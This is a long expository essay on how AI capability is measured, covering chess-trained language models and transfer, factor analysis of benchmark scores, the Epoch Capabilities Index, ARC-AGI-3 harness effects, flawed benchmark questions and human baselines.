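Several teams have trained language models on large amounts of chess and taken high scores on chess tests as a sign that the models understand the game. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested this inference by building KinGPT, a model that could hardly understand anything. It has 25 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and he trained it only on chess positions paired with the best move. Nearly all of the 13.4 million positions came from puzzles, and he removed the ones he planned to test it on.

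On 300 puzzles that ask for checkmate in one, two or three moves, KinGPT found a correct move in 85 percent of positions. ChessGPT, a model more than a hundred times larger and trained on games, puzzles, commentary and chess websites, found one in 28 percent. With ten tries at each position, ChessGPT reached 59 percent.

KinGPT also found the first move in 70 percent of puzzles on 20 themes, compared with roughly 50 percent for C1-4B, a newer model with 4 billion parameters. This comparison is looser because the makers of C1-4B hadn't released their puzzles, so Tang drew his own sample from the same themes.

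A small program can outscore larger models on chess puzzles by matching patterns, so a puzzle score is weak evidence that a model understands chess, let alone anything else. The larger models may still do more than match patterns, because different processes can produce the same score.

KinGPT's skill may not carry over within chess. Tang trained another version on positions from full games between engines, and it found a correct move in only 2 percent of the puzzle positions and a legal one in 28 percent. He takes this as a sign that the kind of position matters a great deal. But this version trained on fewer than 55,000 positions, about 1/240 as many as the puzzle version, so the smaller amount of training could explain the failure just as well.

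Tang recommends pairing a general language model with a chess engine that checks its moves, instead of training the model on chess. With this arrangement, RedPajama, a model without chess training, found a correct move in 21 percent of positions, up from 1 percent. But the engine rejected wrong moves and listed the remaining legal ones, and the model had up to ten tries. In a position with 38 legal moves, which is about average for chess, and only one correct move, ten different random guesses would include the correct one 26 percent of the time. The checking helped the model give legal moves, but the result is not evidence that the model got better at choosing between them.

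### Did chess training improve anything else?

The most interesting evidence for transfer comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, first on examples of chess discussion and of moves from *ChessArena* games. They then rewarded it for choosing moves that Stockfish evaluated as good. In games where the model was given a list of legal moves, training raised its rating from 1335, well below the random player's, to 1776.

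The trained model also improved on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, what they eat and which pet they keep. Its score rose from 25.9 to 48 percent, with gains from 12 to 55 percent on medium-sized puzzles and from zero to 14.5 percent on large ones. None of these puzzles involve chess, so this appears to be the far transfer that Sala and Gobet failed to find in children.

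Before training, the model tended to restate the clues and then jump to a solution that contradicted them. Afterwards it went through the possibilities in order, checked its conclusions and sometimes went back to correct a mistake. This suggests it had learned habits that are useful in both chess and logic puzzles, so the two tasks may have more in common than their subjects imply.

The chess rewards don't seem to have been essential. Models that Liu and colleagues gave the chess examples and then rewarded for solving mathematics or programming problems instead also improved their ZebraLogic scores. These models serve as an active control group for the second stage of training, and the comparison suggests that practice with rewards mattered more than practice at chess.

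Other results were mixed. Replacing some of the mathematics and programming problems with chess raised scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but slightly lowered them on a mathematics test. The chess examples in the first stage could also lower scores on two other programming tests.

The researchers also ran all these tests with the model's reasoning mode off and a tight limit on answer length. In that setting the original Qwen3-8B writes out little of its working, so chess training may have taught it to do with the mode off what it could already do with the mode on. Testing the original model on ZebraLogic with reasoning mode on and the same length limit would help settle this. If it also scored around 48 percent, the chess training would have changed when the model reasons carefully more than how well it can reason.

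## What scores on many benchmarks say about a general ability

The comparison between language models' chess and programming used about seven data points. For other tasks, developers and independent testers have published far more data, with scores for hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks. If models that do well on one test also do well on most others, a single underlying ability might explain this, and a score on one task would help predict scores on the rest.

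Models' scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). One paragraph on Epoch AI's page reverses the last two figures, which looks like a mistake.

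Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people in 1904, as Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, and Spearman proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis, the method that grew out of Spearman's work, explains the correlations among many scores by means of a few unobserved quantities called factors. With one factor, the model is:

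score = loading × common factor + part specific to the test

Each language model has one value of the common factor across all tests. Each test has its own loading, which is how strongly its scores follow the factor. The specific part of a score covers everything else, including luck and any skill that only that test requires. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this view with the assumption behind many leaderboards that each benchmark measures an unrelated ability.

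Suppose the scores and the factor all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the specific parts are unrelated to the factor and to each other. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 81 percent for the first test and 64 percent for the second. In practice, the analyst starts from the correlations and looks for loadings that reproduce them. A factor that accounts for much of the correlation among all the tests is called a general factor.

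Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation. This sum is called the first component, and in human test batteries it typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation, according to Krakauer.

A strong general factor would mean that one number summarises the models well, so we could roughly predict a missing score from the others. It wouldn't explain why the scores correlate. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce the same pattern. If there were 100 small, unrelated skills and each test used 60 of them at random, two tests would share about 36 skills. If all the skills counted equally, the two tests' scores would correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor even though the test-takers had no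 general ability. Scores might also correlate because separate abilities help each other develop, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

A general factor also describes how test-takers differ, not how good they are, so a group of very weak models could have a strong general factor. It applies only to the kind of test-taker in the data, so we can't infer anything about chess engines from a general factor among language models.

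### Two unrelated skills that improve together

Suppose a company releases one model a year for eight years. One team works on translation and another on geometry, and nothing that either team does helps the other. Translation scores rise by 10 points a year on average and geometry scores by 8, with some ups and downs around the trend:

| Year | Translation | Trend | Difference | Geometry | Trend | Difference |
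|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | +4 | 21 | 18 | +3 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | −4 | 23 | 26 | −3 |
| 3 | 34 | 30 | +4 | 31 | 34 | −3 |
| 4 | 36 | 40 | −4 | 45 | 42 | +3 |
| 5 | 46 | 50 | −4 | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | +4 | 61 | 58 | +3 |
| 7 | 66 | 70 | −4 | 69 | 66 | +3 |
| 8 | 84 | 80 | +4 | 71 | 74 | −3 |

The two sets of scores correlate at 0.97, and their first principal component accounts for 99 percent of the variation. Someone who saw only the scores might well conclude that translation and geometry depend on the same ability.

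The differences from the trend show whether a model is better or worse than expected for its release date. Both skills are on the same side of their trends in four of the years and on opposite sides in the other four. The correlation between the differences is exactly zero.

Translation scores correlate with release year at 0.985, and geometry scores at 0.987. The product of these, 0.97, equals the full correlation between the two skills. This is the rule for multiplying loadings again, with release year as the common factor.

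Shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age, so they correlate strongly among children in a primary school, but much less within a class of seven-year-olds. Psychologists can remove the effect of age by comparing people of the same age, but studies of language models often include models released years apart, and the later ones are usually larger and trained on more data with better methods. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies tune them for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI warns of a similar problem with its own correlations, since models released years apart will differ on almost any task.

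But subtracting the trend can remove too much. If one general ability improved every year and raised both scores, the subtraction would remove that improvement along with everything else that changed over time. The remaining correlation comes only from differences between models of about the same date. If it is still high, growth over time can't fully explain the original correlation, but if it has fallen, the lost part could have been either a coincidence of timing or real general progress.

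### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, so no single one can track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many of them into one scale by giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Elo's curve has the same slope for every pair of players, but here each benchmark has its own. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

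Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on several of the same benchmarks made it possible to put the rest on one scale, much as six rated players did for the whole 1972 Brazilian championship. The formula explained 71 percent of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent for those with more than 40.

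The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach. According to Epoch AI, it now combines 41 benchmarks and fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These anchors are as arbitrary as Elo's choice of 2000 for a strong club player. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ because the size of its intervals depends on the statistical model's assumptions. An increase from 120 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in ability as an increase from 150 to 160.

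The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the index's rise over time doesn't come from assuming that newer models are better. But leaving out the dates doesn't remove the shared trend from the scores. The formula would also fit the invented translation and geometry scores well, with one "capability" that rose every year.

For the same reason, an index like this can easily agree with other measures of progress. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built its own capability scale, which had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models and 0.93 with Epoch's index across 504. The paper says that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks", and it leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several.

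Ho and colleagues used a single number for general ability for simplicity. They don't claim to have shown that there is only one such ability, and they say that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. The result also depends on which tests exist. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, and they think their collection probably includes too much mathematics and reasoning.

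### Taking size and date out of the scores

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed a public leaderboard of models whose size (number of parameters) was known. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor that seemed to be mostly a stand-in for size. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted by each model's size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounted for some of the agreement between tests, but much of it remained.

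Kearns wanted to measure capabilities, so a factor that mostly reflects size was a problem. It's less of a problem for the claim that models have a general ability. If adding parameters and training makes a model better at nearly everything, size may be a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation for the scores.

Companies mostly don't publish the size of their newest models, so *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead. Its data came from a leaderboard captured in July 2026, with scores for 421 model configurations across twelve benchmarks. One model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations. The main results come from the only 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

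In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation that the tests shared. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, that share fell to 59.6 percent. The drop of 14.9 points was just under the 15 that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial effect. More importantly, the 95 percent interval for the change ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so it isn't clear that the adjustment made any difference. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24 points.

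Comparing models from the same period is another way to limit the effect of the trend. Using four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component captured 92 percent of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, but 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onwards. The drop would fit with companies beginning to specialise in reasoning. But four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component must capture at least a third of the variation. Krakauer rightly treats the result as provisional.

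### When one factor is enough and when it isn't

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step office-style tasks. Zhu called them economic benchmarks and asked whether they measure anything that a general score misses, but two reasonable ways of checking gave opposite answers.

Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own, counting a factor only if it captured more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. In the original scores, the second factor had a value of 0.91, well below the required 1.57. There was still only one factor after adjusting for date, so by this test there was no separate economic ability.

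The other was to hide one economic benchmark at a time and predict its scores from the remaining eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77 percent of the variation. Three factors explained 81 percent, and they reduced prediction error too consistently for the improvement to be chance. The extra information in the three factors also helped predict the eight other benchmarks, so it wasn't specifically about economic tasks.

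These results are compatible if some differences between the models help with prediction but are too small to stand out as a factor among 96 configurations. The improvement appeared with the linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Because the other three economic benchmarks stayed in the data each time, Zhu didn't test how well academic benchmarks alone predict economic ones.

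One overall score would give a buyer most of the information in the twelve separate scores. But a leaderboard that mixes models released months apart will partly rank them by release date, and a buyer choosing between two current models needs to know how those two differ.

### Do tests with different names measure different things?

Two mathematics exams should rank pupils in much the same order because they test the same ability, and this agreement is called convergent validity. A mathematics exam and a French exam should agree less, which is called discriminant validity. If the French results match the mathematics results as closely as those of a second mathematics exam do, the exams may be measuring something else, such as how well pupils handle exams.

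Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran this kind of check on 53 models and 56 benchmarks, but dropped eight of the benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems. They grouped the tests by the concept each was supposed to measure. Apart from summarization, the capability tests often agreed as well across concepts as within them. For example, a reasoning test was about as close to a knowledge test as to another reasoning test.

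For each pair of benchmarks, they also predicted held-out answers to individual questions, using either one ability shared by both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities raised the score by only 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests.

Either a broad ability that helps with every test or similarity among the tests would produce these results. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, the scoring method was a better predictor of whether two benchmarks' results agreed than the concept they were meant to measure. Benchmarks that used another language model to grade free-form answers mostly grouped together. Some of what looks like general ability could therefore be skill at producing answers that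 a particular kind of grader scores highly.

The BBQ benchmark shows that a test can measure the wrong thing. It is meant to detect social bias, but Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about missing information.

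Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, which shows that positive correlations aren't inevitable in this kind of data.

Desai and colleagues didn't subtract the dominant general dimension before comparing concepts, so it may hide smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge. They did get similar results for models released before and after October 2024. That makes it less likely that a few very old and very new models produced the pattern, although each group still spans a range of dates.

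*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. The paper calls this strong evidence of a general capability, but also says it exposes a limitation of current testing, because so many benchmarks measure the same thing.

### Missing definitions

It's hard to tell whether reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities in a language model if the tests have no clear definition of either. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 articles and found that 78 percent defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. So only about 41 percent of all the articles had a widely accepted definition. Just over half gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical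 tests to compare results.

Choosing questions because they are easy to obtain also causes problems, and 27 percent of the benchmarks used this method at least in part. The review mentions AIME, an American mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on these questions and still fail with larger numbers. Another 21 percent of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format, which adds a skill that few of them set out to test.

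The articles date from 2018 to 2024, so the review doesn't cover the newest benchmarks. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers need a theory of how an ability produces right and wrong answers, as well as a better definition of the ability. Reporting a plain average already assumes one such theory, in which a score is the true ability plus random error and every question is equally informative. The formula for the Epoch index assumes something else, and so would a model based on separate skills. In such a model, a test-taker might need both addition and subtraction to answer 3 + 4 − 1, so being excellent at addition wouldn't make up for not being able to subtract. Depending on the theory, two language models with the same number of correct answers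 can get different ability estimates.

Most of these theories were developed for people and treat mistakes as random. A language model's mistakes are often not random, because rephrasing a question or changing the settings can shift its scores in a consistent direction. If such a shift affects a model on many tests at once, factor analysis will count it as part of the common factor. Jo and Wilson don't say which theory is right, but they want researchers to state which one they are using and what could make their estimate wrong.

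Measurement doesn't have to wait for a good theory. People used thermometers long before they understood heat, but they could check them against ice and boiling water. General capability has no equivalent fixed points, and comparing benchmarks with one another can't provide them.

### One ability or many separate efforts

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation left after the first component. In its data, the first component accounted for about half the variation and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at using a computer to carry out tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

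The analysis filled in missing scores using those of models with similar results, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Still, the second component fits the errors Ho and colleagues found in their single-number formula. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

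Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a company that improves that ability gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and companies improve all of them because customers want them all. The translation and geometry teams are an example of the contingent world.

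Both descriptions fit parts of the history. Early language models learned to predict the next word in ordinary web text and, with little work on each task, began to beat specialised programs at many language tasks, which looks deep. Anthropic's concentration on coding didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics, and companies now spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which looks more contingent. *BenchScope* (2026) cites evidence that improving one skill can weaken another, since training a model to reason at length improved its formal reasoning but made it worse at following instructions.

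Some language models of 2025 solved contest mathematics but played chess like casual amateurs, presumably because few companies had trained them much on chess. This also fits better with the contingent world, in which a model's abilities depend on what its developer chose to train it on. But the small model that improved at logic puzzles after training on chess and other problems suggests that some habits carry over from one kind of task to another.

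The difference matters most for tasks that nobody prepared a model for. In the deep world, a high score across the usual benchmarks would be evidence that the model will do well on a new task, while in the contingent world it would be evidence only if the new task resembled something in the training. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the general dimension, but outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

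A developer could run a more direct experiment by training two copies of the same model, giving one extra practice at coding and the other the same amount of practice at something else, and then testing both on tasks that neither kind of practice covered. Public leaderboards can't replace this experiment because they compare models that differ in size, data and training at once.

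## Fixed tests and human baselines in 2025 and 2026

The Epoch index draws on many tests at once, but people usually base the claim that machines have reached human level on a single test. For chess, AI Impacts estimated that programs needed about 49 years to get from a beginner's level to above the best player. The same project dated four other crossings in 2020:

| Task | Machines at beginner level | Machines at top human level | Years between |
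|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Classifying images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Most of these dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts the period in 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM showed a draughts program on television. It's unclear how well the program played, and part of the evidence is that IBM's share price reportedly rose 15 points after shareholders saw it. The period ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title without winning a game. The draws mean it was probably close to Tinsley's level, but they don't show that it was better.

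StarCraft is a computer game in which players build bases and armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, took the starting date of 1998 from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional 5–0. Korzekwa lists that performance as superhuman in his table but claims only a high professional level in his text, since the opponent seems to have ranked 13th in that year's world circuit. The two dates also come from different games, because the 1998 programs played the original StarCraft and AlphaStar played its sequel.

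The end date for Go is the most certain. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and a version from October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points. Grace (2020) points out in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that the October version would have been at least Ke Jie's equal even if the May version could beat him only 11 percent of the time. The early record is much worse because Go programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

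In the image task, a system sees a photograph from a large collection called ImageNet and gets five guesses at what it shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the beginner's level on five people, a mix of its staff and their friends, who had no time limit. They got between 74 and 89 percent right, with a median of 81. The top human level comes from the better of two annotators who had studied the categories. That person's error rate was 5.1 percent.

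AlexNet, a neural network, got 84.7 percent right in 2012, which beat the median of the five people but not the best of them. In 2015 another network had an error rate of 4.5 percent, 0.6 points lower than the annotator's. But the annotator had labelled only 1,500 images, so the annotator's error rate is uncertain by about 1.1 points either way, more than the gap between the two. In January 2024, AIhub (2024) still described people as better than such models at recognising objects in real use.

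### Recent rises

Machines have gone from failing to passing several recent tests within months. Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, took longer than most. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20 percent until 2024, five years after he published the puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that took people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. The winner of that year's competition scored 24 percent with a small model, and in February 2026 Google reported 77.1 percent for its much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

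ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. Players see a grid of coloured cells and get no instructions, so they must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the games, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the harness ARC Prize uses to compare companies, and 99.9 percent under a different one.

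Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of its hardest mathematics problems, rose almost as quickly. The best score was about 5 percent in July 2025 and 97.6 percent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the second figure to 98 percent. Astra later solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

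Percentages on ARC-AGI-3 are easy to misread, because they depend on how economically a machine plays as well as on whether it wins. Each game has several levels, and for each level the machine finishes, its score is roughly:

level score = (human number of actions / machine's number of actions)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 percent for the level. At five times as many it gets 4 percent, and the testers stop it there to save money. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, finishing only the first, as efficiently as the baseline, earns 1/15 of the total, or 6.7 percent. A model that did this in about one game in thirteen, and nothing else, would match the best launch score of 0.5 percent.

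The squaring makes progress look sudden. A model that finishes every level but takes five times as many actions as people scores 4 percent. If a later version finishes the same levels in only as many actions as people take, it scores 100 percent.

### Why a short crossing need not mean faster progress

The makers of these tests look for tasks that current machines can't do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the survey presents each new version as a response to progress on the one before. Researchers picked StarCraft II largely because it was popular and difficult for AI, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. Machine scores on a test chosen this way start near zero, and the test's makers replace it once machines do well.

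In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who always charts the newest test will see one steep rise after another, even if machines are improving at a constant rate.

Tests also differ in how much models must improve to go from low scores to high ones. Under the formula behind the Epoch index, going from 5 to 95 percent on a benchmark takes a gain in index points equal to 5.9 divided by the benchmark's slope. With the slopes Epoch AI gives, that is 28 points for ARC-AGI and 74 for WeirdML. Models that gained a steady 14 points a year would need two years for ARC-AGI and more than five for WeirdML.

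The width of the human range matters in the same way. Chess programs went from a rating of 800 to Kasparov's 2851 in 49 years, or about 42 points a year. If AI Impacts had measured from a grandmaster's 2500 instead of a beginner's 800, crossing the human range would have taken about eight years, even at the same average rate of improvement.

Still, the ARC-AGI-3 result reflects more than test design. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that machines would need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had designed the test to expose a weakness and predicted that the weakness would last. That prediction failed within six months, which is better evidence of progress than the steepness of the curve.

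Because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) likewise treats ARC as a way to diagnose how a system reasons, not as a definition of reasoning.

### The harness

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent came out on the same day. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort under two harnesses, and these are four of the levels:

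| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for its next move. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long (compaction). TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher under the adapter with reasoning switched off than under the Standard harness at maximum effort.

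OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games under the official harness and 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

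The Standard harness is better for measuring progress since March because it holds conditions nearly the same for every company's models. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking one move ago. Scores from the two are not comparable, but a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same comparison.

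A harness can also contain solutions that people worked out. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without the harness and 97.1 percent with it, but on another it scored 0 percent either way. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses do not measure general progress. The settings in the Provider Adapter are different because nobody built them around these games, and OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and its coding tool.

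IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first model to reach 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Its gain over its predecessor is 0.1 points if compared with the adapter score, or 37 points if compared with the Standard score.

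### Faulty questions

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems, while the original had 50, so the scores of 5 percent in 2025 and 97.6 percent in 2026 come from different sets of problems.

Dropping seven problems can't account for much of the rise. A model with 5 percent on the original set had solved two or three problems, and three out of 43 is still only 7 percent. Wrong answer keys could have mattered more, because correct answers would have been marked wrong. The early scores may have been somewhat too low, but errors are unlikely to explain most of a 90-point gap.

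In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests check the result. Some of these tests were faulty, which affected the top of the scale. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the set. At least 59.4 percent of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

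That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A programmer who fixed every bug correctly could score as little as 84 percent. On a benchmark like this, a model that goes from 80 to 90 percent may have improved at programming or at guessing details that the faulty tests require. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

### Exposure in training

OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training. ARC Prize has published evidence suggesting that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had seen ARC data too. ARC's puzzles store each colour as a number, and the instructions to the models mention neither ARC nor the code for the colours. But while solving a puzzle, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its working, using the correct numbers.

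This shows that Gemini knew the format, which is public, but not that it had seen the private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that training can also prepare a model for the private puzzles indirectly. A company can ask a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC style, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the ones it got right. After millions of these, the private puzzles may contain little that is new to the model, even though it has never seen them. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, perhaps unintentionally.

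The first two versions were open to this because their private puzzles resembled the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 came with 1,000 public training puzzles (*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games, and its designers deliberately made the 110 private games different from those. That makes copying harder, but a company could still commission thousands of unfamiliar games and train a model on them. A model that became good at unfamiliar games this way would have learned something useful, but it would also have had much more preparation than the people it is compared with, who had never seen the format before.

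One way to check for exposure is to change a puzzle slightly. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* proposes controlled variations, some that preserve the rule behind a puzzle and some that alter it. A solver that understands the rule should change its answer only when the rule changes.

### Which people set the human baseline

ARC Prize claims that humans can solve 100 percent of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which is true because of how it selected them. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed it. It sent the rest back to the developers.

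A rule like this makes human performance look much better than the average person's. Suppose each person has a 30 percent chance of solving a game and ten people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is 85 percent. *ARCANA* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, shows the same gap in real data. Its 80 undergraduates answered correctly 69 percent of the time, but 96 percent of the tasks were solved by at least two people.

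OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average ARC-AGI-3 tester scored 48 percent on the public games. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol was still below average in July, at 38.3 percent. The average tester would presumably score lower on the private games, which are harder, so Astra's 62.7 percent is probably above average even under the less favourable harness.

Astra's efficiency figure uses a different baseline. ARC Prize says in its summary that Astra used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96 percent of levels, but that median includes only players who finished the level. If three people out of ten finish, the median finisher is the second-best of the ten, so beating the baseline is more impressive than the summary implies.

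However, the testers had little reason to limit their actions. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, but nothing extra for solving it quickly. They also cost much less than Astra, at around $13 per attempt plus any bonus. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game.

"Human level" can mean different things within a single table. *VISTA* (2026) compares a system with people on three tests. The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 comes from a study of 486 members of the public, the one for a collection of other games is the median of 106 people recruited online, and the one for a set of visual puzzles is the average of 16 adults with degrees.

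*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took a test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. Developers with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them.

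The same questions would have improved the ImageNet comparison. Results from five unpaid people and one diligent annotator showed roughly how well people performed, but were not enough to establish the year in which machines surpassed them.

### Human working time as a scale

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. Skilled people do each task against the clock, and then models attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

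chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task time / horizon)^slope)

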